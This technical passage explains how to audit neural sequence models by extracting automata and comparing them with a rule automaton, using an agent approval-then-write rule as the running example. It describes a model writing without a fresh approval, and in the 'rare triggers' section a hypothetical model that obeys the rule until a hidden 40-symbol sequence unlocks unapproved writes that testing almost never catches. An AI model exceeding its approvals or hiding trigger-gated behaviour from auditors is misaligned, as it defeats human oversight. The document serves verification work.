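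Running the model on the inputs where the two automata differ narrows the range. If this check confirms 80 percent of the differences, c is 0.4 percent and f is 0.1 percent. Missed errors then make up at most 0.9 percent, so the model's disagreement lies between 0.4 and 1.3 percent. To lower the upper end, the auditor needs a more faithful automaton. With an infidelity of at most 0.1 percent, the range would have been 0.4 to 0.6 percent even before the check.

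The calculation works only if all three shares refer to the same distribution. For example, the mistaken copy's 2.1 percent infidelity on the model's own strings puts no limit on the model's errors on uniform strings.

When the extracted automaton is equivalent to the guide, as the copy is, c and f are zero, and every disagreement in the fidelity test is an error by the model. An auditor who gets this result should continue the fidelity test for longer, because it now tests the model directly against the guide.

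### Confirmed errors and clean results

A clean result is only as reliable as the test of the extracted automaton's fidelity, but a confirmed error stands even if that automaton is wrong about most other strings. An extraction too poor to support a clean result can therefore still supply useful test strings.

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a method with the same asymmetry. The method learns an automaton for just the strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids, rather than for the whole network. If this automaton accepts any string, the network certainly breaks the rule, and the method returns real examples. If it accepts none, the probability of a violation has a proven upper limit.

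This approach avoids adding states for behaviour unrelated to the rule. But the learner's first hypothesis may be that there are no errors, and only a test string that contains one can refute it. In the running example, with ε and δ at 5 percent, the first test uses 74 strings. If the model generates them, there is about a 21 percent chance that none breaks the rule. The method would then report no errors, which is consistent with its guarantee because the true error rate of 2.1 percent is below 5 percent.

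### What no algorithm can decide

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent language model and every PDFA, whether the two are equivalent. The networks in the proof compute with exact fractions and use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network can simulate any computer program, one step for each symbol it reads.

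The proof uses a network with a single symbol, *a*. While the simulated program runs, the network assigns probability 1/2 to *a* and 1/2 to *stop*. If the program halts, the probability of *a* rises to 2/3. A one-state PDFA that always assigns 1/2 to each therefore matches the network if and only if the program never halts. Deciding equivalence would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 to be unsolvable in general.

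The problem remains when the auditor compares only sets of strings, as the same network shows. A truncation rule might keep only symbols with a probability above 0.4. While the program runs, the network may stop after any number of a's. If the program halts, the probability of stop falls to 1/3 and the rule removes the stop symbol. So no algorithm can always decide whether a DFA accepts exactly the network's truncated support. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) also points out that no algorithm can always compute an exact distance between a network and an automaton, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

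The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every network, but a proof about a particular network may still be possible. An auditor can also look for errors by checking all strings in order of length. This search will eventually find a disagreement if there is one, but it never ends if there isn't. Sampling can estimate how often the network and the automaton disagree on a chosen distribution.

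Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so a recurrent network has finitely many states, and it is decidable in principle whether it matches an automaton. This is little help in practice, since a vector of 50 numbers with 16 bits each can take 2⁸⁰⁰ values. Marzouk and de la Higuera also studied an easier question, whether any single string's probability differs by more than c between a network and a probabilistic automaton. If the probabilities that each model assigns to all strings add up to 1, an algorithm can answer this by going through strings until both models have assigned a total of at least 1 − c, because no remaining string can differ by more than c. But the question is NP-hard when it covers only strings up to a given length, even for networks that need only two bits per number. This means that no fast general algorithm is known.

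Checking strings one at a time can also miss a common error. In the running example, the forbidden strings have a total probability of about 0.021, but the most probable one, aww, has a probability of only 0.0021. A threshold of c = 0.01 would therefore miss all of them.

### Long strings and rare triggers

If the model's language isn't regular, every DFA disagrees with it somewhere, and the auditor can only estimate how often. Weiss and colleagues describe a network for which even a DFA with 134 states did little better than chance on the training data. They suspect that no small DFA could represent the network.

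Whether the automaton matches the model can also depend on the length of the test strings. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) found that all the networks it tested learned short strings from the Tomita languages well, but only some kinds remained reliable on long ones. Similarly, the transformers that failed at Parity only after about 17 symbols would have passed any test on shorter strings. The 2018 paper also notes that thorough fidelity tests are difficult because the number of strings grows exponentially with length. With two symbols, there are 1,024 strings of length 10 and about 10³⁰ of length 100. An auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for different lengths and not assume that it holds beyond the longest strings tested.

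A fault can also depend on one particular sequence. Muškardin mentions combination locks, automata in which only one exact sequence reaches a certain state, as a case where random testing tends to stop too early. Suppose a model follows the approval rule until it has read a particular sequence of 40 approvals and writes, and allows ww from then on. A uniformly random string has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of beginning with that sequence. Guided tests don't help much, because the model behaves normally until the sequence is complete, so its outputs don't indicate how much of the sequence a test has matched. The W-method would have to allow for about 40 extra states, which would require more than two trillion different middle parts.

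Sampling strings from the model reveals such a trigger only if the model generates it often enough. If one string in a million contains the trigger and then breaks the rule, a test with 993 strings has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the error. Finding it with 95 percent probability takes about three million strings. L⋆ can work out the rest of the lock from a single example, so the hard part is finding the first one. The auditor can start further tests from suspicious sequences in incident logs or training data, but these cover only triggers that somebody already has reason to suspect.

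## Comparing the extracted automaton with the guide

The extracted automaton and the guide both have finitely many states, so an algorithm can compare them on every string, including strings longer than any test would contain. The comparison yields witness strings, which one automaton accepts and the other rejects. The auditor can also use it to measure how much the two languages differ, but the result depends on which of several measures is used. For the same two automata, one measure can be close to 100 percent while another is close to zero.

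### Building the product automaton

The product automaton runs both automata on the same string. Each of its states is a pair (p, q), where p is a state of the extracted automaton E and q is a state of the guide G. It starts in the pair of start states, and each symbol σ moves both halves together:

δ((p, q), σ) = (δ_E(p, σ), δ_G(q, σ)).

A pair (p, q) is accepting if exactly one of p and q is accepting (exclusive or, XOR). The product therefore accepts exactly the strings that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

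In the running example, suppose the extraction has correctly returned the model's three-state automaton. There are nine possible pairs, but the start pair leads to only five of them:

| Pair (extracted, guide) | Next on a | Next on w | Extracted accepts? | Guide accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | (1, 1) | (D, D) | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, D) | yes | yes |
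| (1, D) | (1, D) | (1, D) | yes | no |
| (D, D) | (D, D) | (D, D) | no | no |

Only (1, D) accepts under the XOR condition. The auditor finds the shortest string that reaches it using breadth-first search, which visits all pairs one symbol away from the start, then all new pairs two symbols away, and so on. The search finds (1, 1) and (D, D) after one symbol, (1, 0) after aw, and (1, D) after aww, so aww is the shortest witness. If the search runs out of new pairs without finding an accepting one, the automata are equivalent.

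The search takes little compute because it doesn't query the model. If one automaton has n states and the other has m, there are at most n × m pairs of states to check. Bhattamishra and colleagues extracted a 189-state automaton from a transformer imperfectly trained on a bracket language. The intended DFA has 8 states, so there are at most 1,512 pairs. They listed 1,000 witnesses in 16 seconds for a 26-state automaton extracted from a transformer trained on Parity.

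The shortest witness has at most n + m − 2 symbols. This bound comes from running the minimisation procedure on the combined states of both automata. The procedure starts with two groups and can end with at most n + m, one for each state. Every round before the last adds at least one group, so at most n + m − 2 rounds can add groups. Each of these rounds allows the string that separates the two start states to be one symbol longer. For the bracket automata, the limit is 195 symbols.

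This comparison works only if the guide includes its dead state. Without that state, the product has no transition for the second w in aww, and a program that abandons such paths will report no difference.

The automata differ on infinitely many strings exactly when some path through the product from the start to an accepting pair contains a loop. In the example, the letter a leads from (1, 1) back to (1, 1), so adding more a's at the front of aww always gives another witness. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, used such loops to look for systematic faults in recurrent networks. They took a string that the network wrongly accepted, found the loops along its path through the product, and repeated each loop between 1 and 100 times. If the network wrongly accepted more than 20 of the resulting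 strings, they called the loop a "faulty flow". They found one for 81 of 109 errors. For the error abcee, the loop was abce, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings made by repeating abce and adding an e.

### Over-permissive and over-restrictive errors

The XOR condition mixes two kinds of disagreement. To separate them, the auditor tests two inclusions:

- Is every string that the extracted automaton accepts also in the guide's language? A pair where only the extracted automaton accepts shows that it isn't, and any string leading there points to an over-permissive error.
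- Is every string in the guide's language also one that the extracted automaton accepts? A pair where only the guide accepts shows that it isn't, and any string leading there points to an over-restrictive error.

In the running example, the first test finds aww. The second finds nothing, because none of the five pairs combines an accepting guide state with a rejecting state of the extracted automaton, so every error is over-permissive.

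Testing separately for missing and forbidden strings matters most when one kind of error has much shorter witnesses than the other. A search that lists all disagreements in order of length may return thousands of missing strings before the first forbidden one, even if the auditor mainly cares about forbidden strings.

Inclusion tests also work with a guide that covers only part of what the model should do. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prefer them to equality tests because the intended language is often not regular. For example, no DFA accepts exactly the valid XML documents, since tags can nest without limit. But for a fixed set of tags, a DFA can check that every opening tag is eventually followed by a closing tag of the same name. Every valid document has this property, so a network that accepts a string without it has made an error.

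An auditor can use one guide containing every string the model may allow and another containing strings it must allow. In the running example, the first could be the approval rule and the second (aw)*, which would require that the agent can always write after a fresh approval. With top-p at 0.9, the model generates only strings of a's, so it passes the first test but fails the second because it cannot generate aw. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the second kind of guide to test robustness. They take a string that the network accepts, build an automaton for all strings within a few edits of it, and check whether the network accepts those too.

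### Counting the strings

The auditor may also want to know how many strings the two automata disagree on. The product gives this without listing any strings. The number of strings of length n + 1 that lead to a pair is a sum over the transitions into that pair, where each transition contributes the number of strings of length n that lead to its source. The running example gives these counts:

| Length | Both accept | Only the extracted automaton accepts | Both reject |
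|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 31 |

Up to length 5, the extracted automaton accepts 32 strings and the guide accepts 20, all of which the extracted automaton accepts too. Three standard measures follow from these numbers:

- Precision is the share of the extracted automaton's strings that the guide permits: 20/32 = 0.625.
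- Recall is the share of the guide's strings that the extracted automaton accepts: 20/20 = 1.
- Overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, is the share of the strings accepted by at least one automaton that both accept: 20/32 = 0.625.

Over-permissive errors lower precision and over-restrictive errors lower recall. Both kinds lower overlap, so the auditor can't tell them apart from overlap alone. Overlap equals precision here only because no strings are missing.

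All three measures leave out the strings that both automata reject. Including them would give an agreement of 51/63, or 81 percent, but such a figure is not very informative when a language is sparse. For the language (10)*, which contains only one string of length 20, an automaton that rejects everything would agree with the guide on all but one of the 1,048,576 binary strings of that length.

The results also depend heavily on the maximum string length. The extracted automaton accepts 524,288 strings of length 20, and the guide permits only 10,946 of them, so precision at that length is about 2 percent. Each extra symbol doubles the number of strings that the extracted automaton accepts but multiplies the number that the guide permits by only about 1.618. Precision therefore falls towards zero as the strings get longer, although the two automata differ in only one transition.

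Entropy-based measures compare how fast the number of strings in each language grows with length, so they do not require a maximum length. The entropy of a language here is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the number of its strings grows with each added symbol. It is 1 for the extracted automaton and 0.694 for both the guide and the set of strings that the two automata share. Dividing the entropy of the shared strings by that of the extracted automaton gives an entropy-based precision of 0.694, and dividing it by that of the guide gives a recall of 1.

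But a model can make infinitely many errors without changing the growth rate. Suppose a model followed the approval rule except that it tolerated one ww in each string. The number of forbidden strings it allowed would grow by the same factor of 1.618 in the long run, so its entropy-based precision would be a perfect 1. Ordinary precision, computed separately for each length, would still fall towards zero as the length increased, because longer strings have more places for the one ww. The entropy ratio is also undefined for a language like (10)*, whose number of strings per length doesn't grow, because its entropy is zero and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

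### Precision and recall on a test suite

The auditor can calculate precision and recall on a chosen set of test strings instead of counting all strings up to some length. This also helps software engineers check how well a state machine inferred from a program matches a reference model. In *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, Walkinshaw and Bogdanov give this check as one use for comparing state machines, and they consider both the machines' structure and their languages. The language matters more for an audit, since two automata can have different states and transitions and still accept the same strings.

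The choice of test strings affects the result as much as the maximum length does. For the three-state guide, the W-method produced ten strings: a, w, aa, aw, wa, ww, aaw, aww, waw and www. The extracted automaton accepts five of these, and the guide accepts four of those five and none of the others. Precision on this suite is therefore 0.8 and recall is 1. The strings aren't a sample of what the model accepts, so 0.8 doesn't estimate what fraction of the model's strings the guide permits. Such a suite is better for checking whether the two automata differ.

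### Weighing strings by their probability

Users of a language model don't receive all strings equally often, so they may care more about how often a generated string breaks the rule. The auditor can calculate this on the product if the model's probabilities depend only on the state of the extracted automaton, as they do in the running example. Let v(p, q) be the probability that a string ends in disagreement when the product is currently in the pair (p, q), and let d(p, q) be 1 if that pair accepts and 0 otherwise. Then

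v(p, q) = P(stop | p) × d(p, q) + the sum over all symbols σ of P(σ | p) × v(δ((p, q), σ)).

In the pair (1, D), the rule is already broken and the model will eventually stop, so v is 1. For (1, 1) and (1, 0), the formula gives the same two equations as the earlier calculation of how often the mistaken copy of the guide disagrees with the model. So v is 1/34 in (1, 1), and the share of the model's strings that break the rule is 0.7/34, or about 2.1 percent.

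The guide permits about 2.1 percent of the accepted strings of length 20 and, by coincidence, forbids about the same percentage of generated strings. Both figures can be true because the model rarely generates long strings and chooses *a* much more often than *w*. Only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent, of its strings have 20 or more symbols.

In a real network, the probabilities usually vary among prefixes that lead to the same state of the extracted automaton. The auditor can then learn a probabilistic automaton, or sample strings from the model and run the guide on each. The calculation also assumes that the model always stops. Carrasco and colleagues show that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 exactly when generation ends with probability 1. If the model sometimes runs forever, the auditor has to divide the result by the probability of stopping to get the violation rate among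 finished strings.

Carrasco and colleagues use a similar product when the guide serves as a mask, and they build each pair only when the learning algorithm needs it.

The violation rate doesn't measure missing strings, because strings the model excludes never appear in its samples. To measure them, the auditor needs a probability distribution over the guide's strings, which the guide doesn't provide. Bhattamishra and colleagues face the same problem when they generate training data from a DFA. They stop with a fixed probability in accepting states, and whenever they don't stop, they choose evenly among the symbols that avoid the dead state. In the running example, with a stopping probability of 0.3, about 62 percent of the strings generated this way contain no w. These are the only ones the model can generate with top-p at 0.9, although its violation rate is zero.

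### Agreement on every next-symbol label

Bhattamishra and colleagues measure agreement using the next-symbol labels. They sample strings from the model and count a string as a match only if an automaton predicts every label correctly after every prefix. A binary string of 20 symbols has 63 labels, three for each of its 21 prefixes, so random guessing would almost never produce a match.

In the running example, the guide permits 97.9 percent of the model's strings, but the label agreement is 82.5 percent because the guide gets a label wrong on the 17.5 percent of strings that contain a w. The label measure counts a string as a disagreement if the model could have broken the rule while producing it, even if it didn't.

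All these figures describe the same two automata:

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision up to length 5 | 0.625 | What share of the short strings the model can generate is permitted? |
| Recall up to length 5 | 1 | What share of the short permitted strings can the model generate? |
| Overlap up to length 5 | 0.625 | How similar are the two sets of short strings? |
| Precision at length 20 | 0.021 | What share of the strings of that length the model can generate is permitted? |
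| Entropy-based precision | 0.694 | How does the growth in permitted strings compare with the growth in all the model's strings? |
| Precision on ten test strings | 0.8 | What share of the accepted strings in this suite is permitted? |
| Violation rate | 0.021 | How often does a generated string break the rule? |
| Label agreement | 0.825 | How often does the guide correctly predict every choice the model had while generating a string? |

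Such measures can conflict, and Bhattamishra and colleagues' results include an extreme case. For the one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer on (10)*, the extracted automaton and the guide differed on only two strings. Yet the extracted automaton matched all the model's labels on 100 percent of the generated strings, while the guide did so on 0 percent.

The paper doesn't explain the 0 percent, but the likely cause is a difference near the start of the string. The guide allows the empty string. If the model doesn't allow its output to end immediately, the first label is wrong for every string it generates. This is plausible because none of the prompt's six examples is the empty string. The model might instead accept the string 1, which would make the label after the first symbol wrong for every non-empty string in the language. In either case, misclassifying a single string would be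 enough to cause a mismatch on practically every sample.

Counting strings suggests much closer agreement. There are 11 strings in (10)* with at most 20 symbols. If both differences fall within that length, the overlap is at least 9/11, or 82 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the maximum length grows. If the model's only error is to leave out two permitted strings, its violation rate is zero. An auditor who reported only the label agreement would make a nearly correct model look like a complete failure. Label agreement is still useful as a warning that the guide and the model differ somewhere on a common path, and the auditor can then search the product automaton to find where.

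### Learning the difference directly

An auditor who only wants to check one rule may not need an automaton for the whole model. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) develops the on-the-fly method, which applies L⋆ to the set of violating strings. To answer a membership query, a program runs the string on both the model and the guide, and returns yes if the model accepts it and the guide rejects it. The auditor reverses this condition to find over-restrictive errors. To find both kinds of error, the program returns yes whenever the model and the guide give different answers.

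In this setup the guide only has to classify individual strings, so it can be a context-free grammar or even another network instead of a DFA. No algorithm can decide in general whether a context-free language contains every string that a DFA accepts, so extracting an automaton first would not always make it possible to check the model against a context-free guide.

If the extracted automaton accepts any string, the model has at least one violation, because L⋆ creates an accepting state only after a query has returned yes, and each yes comes from running the model. The auditor can read these violations from the table. Other strings that the automaton accepts are only predictions, which the auditor still has to check by running the model.

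If the automaton accepts nothing, the theoretical upper limit on the probability of a violation is the same as for extracting the whole model and then comparing it with the guide. Mayr and colleagues also prove a weaker limit for runs that stop at a maximum number of states with k disagreements in the final test. With ε and δ both at 1 percent, one disagreement raises the limit on the error rate from 1 percent to about 2.2 percent.

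The two approaches can differ greatly in running time. Mayr and colleagues tried both on several recurrent networks, with five runs for each choice of ε and δ. The table gives the range of average times across those choices:

| Rule | Extracting the whole network | Learning the violations | Violations found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket must balance | 3 to 12 s | 0.006 to 1.4 s | no |
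| No second brake without accelerating in between | 68 to 135 s, or no run finished | 0.004 to 0.5 s | no |
| A DNA classifier must follow the definition of a TATA box | no run finished | 5 to 868 s | no |
| Two types of bracket must balance | 20 to 105 s | 24 to 216 s | yes, in some runs |
| No purchase with an empty shopping cart | 8 to 36 s | 103 to 191 s | yes |

Learning the violations was much faster when the network seemed to follow the rule, partly because the automaton for the violations could then be smaller. If there are no violations, a one-state automaton that rejects everything is correct, however complicated the network is. Otherwise, the automaton has to track both the model and the guide, and may need up to n × m states, where n and m are the numbers of states in the model's automaton and the guide. In the running example, the model's automaton and the guide have three states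 each, but the minimal DFA for the violations has five, one for each pair in the product. The auditor can avoid much of this work by stopping at the first violation. For the shopping cart rule, finding one took under 4 seconds on average, although the errors were easy to learn because Mayr and colleagues had deliberately put faulty sequences into the training data.

The braking rule has the same form as the approval rule, with accelerating as the approval and braking as the write. Extraction can produce false alarms, as it did for this rule. Seven extraction runs finished, and five of the resulting automata broke the rule, but the network rejected every witness that the comparison produced. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million sequences for each of the five automata and found no real violation. The direct method produced no such false alarms.

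The direct method can also find errors that a test set misses. Mayr and colleagues checked a network that classified logs from a distributed file system as normal or anomalous. On a test set of 33,600 logs, the network never labelled an anomalous log as normal. They then checked whether it labelled a log as anomalous whenever the log contained a message type absent from its normal training logs. By learning the violations, they found, on average within 6 seconds, a log of this kind that the network had labelled as normal.

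Another experiment compared two networks, one that had learned a Tomita language and one that had learned only part of it. Both passed a test for over-permissive errors, but learning the difference between them showed that they weren't equivalent. Further inspection showed that the second network rejected the empty string, which belongs to the Tomita language. This was an over-restrictive error, which the first test could not have found.

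### Checking the rule during extraction

Khmelnitsky and colleagues combine extraction with the search for violations. They still learn an automaton for the model, but compare every hypothesis with the guide and stop as soon as they have a real error:

1. Let L⋆ propose a hypothesis, and use the product to look for a string that the hypothesis accepts and the guide rejects.
2. If there is such a string, run it on the model. If the model accepts it, report an error and stop. If not, return the string to L⋆ as a counterexample and start again.
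3. If there is no such string, sample random strings and look for one that the model accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If one turns up, return it to L⋆ and start again. If none does, report that the model satisfies the rule.

In the running example, the first hypothesis accepts only strings of a's, all of which the guide permits. The sampling in step 3 can then find aw, and L⋆ uses it to learn the model's three-state automaton. The product of this automaton with the guide yields aww. The model accepts this string, and the procedure stops.

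If the guide permits every string that the hypothesis accepts, then any forbidden string that the model accepts must be one that the hypothesis rejects. The sampling therefore only has to look for strings that the model accepts and the hypothesis rejects. A hypothesis that accepts some permitted strings that the model rejects is still good enough for checking over-permissive errors, so the procedure doesn't use queries to correct it.

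Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on 30 recurrent networks trained on random regular languages, with 138 rules in total and a limit of ten minutes per run:

| Method | Average time | Rules for which it found an error | Average length of the error | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Full extraction, then comparison | 444 s | 30 | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
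| Comparison during extraction | 21 s | 109 | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Comparing during extraction was clearly better than extracting first. The final automata averaged 26 states instead of 319, which suggests that most of the work in full extraction went into details of the networks unrelated to the rules.

The advantage over random sampling is less clear. Sampling found errors for 13 more rules, although its errors were ten times as long and so harder to interpret. Its average time also reflects a much stricter stopping condition. It had to draw about 16.6 million strings before it could report that a network satisfied a rule, while the first test in the other two methods needed about 16,600. If the 16 runs in which sampling found no error all lasted the full ten minutes, they account for about 70 seconds of its 92-second average.

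The method of choosing test strings in step 3 also affected the results. In a second comparison, with a five-minute limit, strings generated from the current hypothesis revealed errors for 109 rules, and random strings revealed errors for 94. A search that favoured strings on which the network was close to changing its answer revealed errors for only 30.

For a single rule that the model probably follows, these results favour learning the violations directly or checking the rule during extraction. Both methods are specific to one guide, however, so a new rule requires a new run. A complete extraction takes longer at first, but the auditor can then compare the extracted automaton with any number of guides, and correct a mistake in a guide without repeating the extraction.

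## Where the differences are found

A single fault can produce any number of witness strings. In the running example, the model's automaton differs from the guide in one transition, yet every string that begins with a and contains ww is a witness. A list of witnesses therefore doesn't show how many faults the model has or where they are. To find out, the auditor looks for where in each string the two automata first differ in what they permit.

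### From a witness to a fault

Each state of an automaton determines which symbols may come next and whether the string may stop. The auditor can compare these permissions for every pair in the product. In the running example, a string can reach three pairs before it enters a dead state:

| Pair (extracted, guide) | Extracted automaton permits | Guide permits |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a, stop | a, stop |
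| (1, 1) | a, w, stop | a, w, stop |
| (1, 0) | a, w, stop | a, stop |

A choice is disputed if only one of the two automata permits it. Every witness contains a disputed choice, because two automata that agree on every symbol of a string, and on whether the string may end after the last one, must both accept it or both reject it. The auditor can therefore group witnesses by the pair and symbol of their first disputed choice. The example has only one disputed choice, w in the pair (1, 0), so all its witnesses fall into one group.

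Grouping strings by the disputed choice they take keeps different faults apart, because a string can pass through a pair where the permissions differ without taking a disputed symbol there. For example, awaww reaches (1, 0) after aw but continues with a, which both automata permit, and takes the disputed w only on its second visit. If the model had another fault further along, a string could pass through (1, 0) without taking the disputed w and then reach that fault.

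If the automata have n and m states and the alphabet has k symbols, there are at most n × m × (k + 1) groups, regardless of the number of witnesses. To get one example from each group, the auditor runs a breadth-first search that follows only choices both automata permit. At each disputed choice, the search takes it and adds the shortest continuation that the permitting automaton accepts.

The transition that causes a difference can come before the disputed choice, where the difference becomes visible. In the example, the difference appears at the second w of aww, but the transition that differs is the one for the first w. The auditor can find this transition by testing the model directly. The access strings of the guide's states are the empty string (state 0), a (state 1) and w (state D). The auditor replaces longer and longer prefixes of the witness with the access string of the guide state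 each prefix leads to. If the model followed the guide, no replacement would change its output.

| Prefix replaced | String run on the model | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | aww | accepts |
| a, by a | aww | accepts |
| aw, by the empty string | w | rejects |
| aww, by w | w | rejects |

The answer changes when the replaced prefix grows from a to aw, so the fault is that the model doesn't return to its starting state when a write follows an approval. This change can be found with the binary search that L⋆ uses on counterexamples, with the guide as the hypothesis, so a witness of 26 symbols needs about five runs. The search assumes that the model classifies the access strings correctly. If the model misclassifies one, that is a simpler error for the auditor to report.

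Weiss and colleagues describe an error that showed up two symbols after its apparent cause. They trained a recurrent language model on correctly nested strings with three types of bracket and the letters a, b and c, which may appear anywhere and should make no difference. During extraction, the automaton jumped from 26 to 47 states. The new automaton and the network both accepted the string `[([a]])`, in which the second closing bracket should be round. But when they followed the string through the automaton, the first mistake appeared to be at the letter a, which led to a different state when it should have changed nothing. Someone who looked only at the wrong bracket might have blamed the network's handling of nesting.

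### Ranking the groups

Suppose the guide also requires a write to use up every approval before the string ends. State 1 of the guide then no longer accepts, and there are two disputed choices. The model's probabilities give the share of generated strings in each group:

| First disputed choice | Shortest witness | Share of generated strings |
|---|---|---|
| stopping with an unused approval | a | 61.8% |
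| writing twice on one approval | aww | 2.1% |

Ranking by length or by probability puts the unused approvals first. Ranking by severity reverses the order if an unused approval is harmless and an unapproved write can destroy a file. The automata contain no information about severity, so the auditor must assign it, for example as a weight for each group. Length mainly helps in understanding a fault, since a short witness has fewer symbols that could have caused it.

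For a real model, the auditor can estimate each group's share by generating strings, running them through the product and counting the first disputed choice in each one. A group that never appears in 1,000 strings has a share below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Errors in that group may still deserve priority if they are severe.

### What an extra state means

By the earlier counting argument, the model makes at least one error if the extracted automaton has more states than the minimal guide. The L⋆ table also gives a minimum number of rows with errors. Access strings that lead to the same guide state all have different rows in the table, but the guide would give them identical rows. At most one of these rows can therefore match the guide, and each of the others contains at least one wrong answer. If the extracted automaton has n states and the guide has m, at least n − m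 access strings have a wrong answer in their row. Each wrong answer comes from running the model on a specific string, which the auditor can look up.

But many rows can contain the same wrong string. Suppose a model follows the rule "odd number of 1s" perfectly except on one string of 13 symbols. All 14 prefixes of that string, including the empty one and the string itself, need their own states, because only they can still lead to the exception. This one error turns an automaton with two states into one with 16. Extra states reliably indicate a fault, but the auditor has to look at the strings that produced them to learn how many errors there are.

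Faults can also appear as missing distinctions. In the running example, state 1 of the extracted automaton is paired with both state 1 and state 0 of the guide, because the model ignores whether a write has used up the approval. The evidence for such a merger is weaker than the evidence for an extra state, because the suffixes tested so far may have failed to separate two strings that another suffix would. The auditor should therefore test a suspicious merger with more suffixes, starting with one that separates the two states in the guide.

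### Small transformers that made no mistakes in 1,000 samples

Bhattamishra and colleagues used these ideas on small transformers that seemed to have learned their languages. Each model generated 1,000 strings, and all of them followed the rule. Yet L⋆nsp extracted automata that were much larger than intended, and the comparison with the guide yielded strings that the models misclassified:

| Rule | Intended states | Extracted states | Example of an error |
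|---|---|---|---|
| odd number of 1s | 2 | 26 | excludes 001 followed by ten 0s |
| two bracket types, depth at most 2 | 8 | 189 | allows eight unnested pairs followed by an extra closing bracket |
| three bracket types, depth at most 3 | 41 | 87 | allows a string of 15 symbols that leaves its first bracket open |
| even number of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 28 | allows a string with thirteen 0s and thirteen 1s |

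The samples contained no errors, but their next-symbol labels did, and L⋆nsp needed only a few of these to start building the larger automata.

For parity, the rule about an odd number of 1s, Bhattamishra and colleagues took 1,000 witnesses from the product and ran them on the transformer. It made the predicted error on 987, and the other 13 were false alarms. The 987 errors represent fewer distinct faults, because each witness has its first disputed choice at one of at most 52 state pairs in the product of a 26-state and a two-state automaton. Two of the published bracket errors illustrate this overlap. Both begin with the same eight pairs and the same extra closing bracket, and one then adds another pair.

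These errors also occur on paths that are rare in the training data, even though the strings are short. A random process generated the training strings by choosing evenly among the permitted symbols. With two types of bracket, three symbols can follow a bracket opened at depth one, and only one of them closes it. Fewer than one training string in 6,561 therefore begins with eight unnested pairs. Similarly, fewer than one string in 8,192 begins with 001 and ten more 0s.

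Longer training fixed the models for all these rules except parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues suspect that a larger transformer trained for longer would also learn parity at these lengths, and kept the faulty model as an illustration. So the bracket language results are evidence that sampling can miss errors, but not that transformers can't learn these languages.

### Two prompted language models

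The same authors then looked for errors in the two sizes of the Byte Latent Transformer, which learned each rule only from a prompt. They measured the fidelity of each extracted automaton on 1,000 new strings, requiring every label to be right. For each rule, they also took the first 500 witnesses in order of length, or all of them if there were fewer, and checked how many the model confirmed. The table gives percentages, including how often the guide itself predicted all of a string's labels:

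| Rule in the prompt | 1B: fidelity | 1B: guide | 1B: confirmed | 7B: fidelity | 7B: guide | 7B: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" repeated | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | no witnesses |
| no 000 | 99.5 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 0 | 99.2 |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 99.8 | 72.1 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 76.6 | 96.6 |
| odd number of 1s | 99.2 | 0 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 2.7 | 97.2 |
| one bracket type, depth at most 4 | 94.0 | 22.9 | 83.2 | 97.8 | 73.3 | 85.0 |

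The extracted automata predicted the models far better than the guide did in almost every case, and most of the predicted errors were real. High fidelity on generated strings did not guarantee an equally high share of confirmed errors, because the witnesses were a different set of strings. The bracket rule had the lowest confirmation rates, which Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute to length. More than 90 of the first 100 witnesses were correct, but few bracket errors had fewer than 20 symbols, so the list soon reached longer strings. Most of the strings used for the extraction were shorter than that, so they provided little information about these longer witnesses.

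To see how the two models differed, they built the product of the two extracted automata for three of the rules and read the shortest strings on which those automata disagreed. The smaller model was mostly over-permissive, and the larger one mostly over-restrictive:

- For the rule with alternating blocks, the smaller model allowed too many alternations, as in 101010. It also allowed strings that fit the pattern with 0 and 1 swapped. The larger model excluded some simple permitted strings, such as 00000. Of 50 strings, the smaller model was wrong on about 60 percent, which leaves about 40 percent for the larger one.
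- For brackets, the smaller model was wrong on 99 of the first 100 strings. It left one or two brackets open or exceeded the depth limit, but didn't seem to close brackets that had never been opened.
- For parity, they found no clear pattern. One pair of examples does show how little the count of 1s mattered at that point. The smaller model allowed both 00111100 and the same string with another 1 at the end, although the rule permits only one of them.

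The published example of excessive depth opens five brackets, closes three, adds one complete pair and stops. It breaks the depth limit and leaves two brackets open. An auditor who groups differences by the first disputed choice would count it as a depth error, and would need other witnesses to show that the model also stops too early.

Comparing two models with each other does not reveal the errors they share. If both wrongly accept a string, it never appears in the product of their automata. The larger model was mostly over-restrictive on strings where the two models disagreed, but this may not describe all its errors. The results also come from top-p at 0.9, and some strings that the larger model excluded might be allowed at a looser setting.

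The method gave no such picture for two types of bracket, because the extraction passed 1,000 states without finishing.

### What a list of the shortest witnesses leaves out

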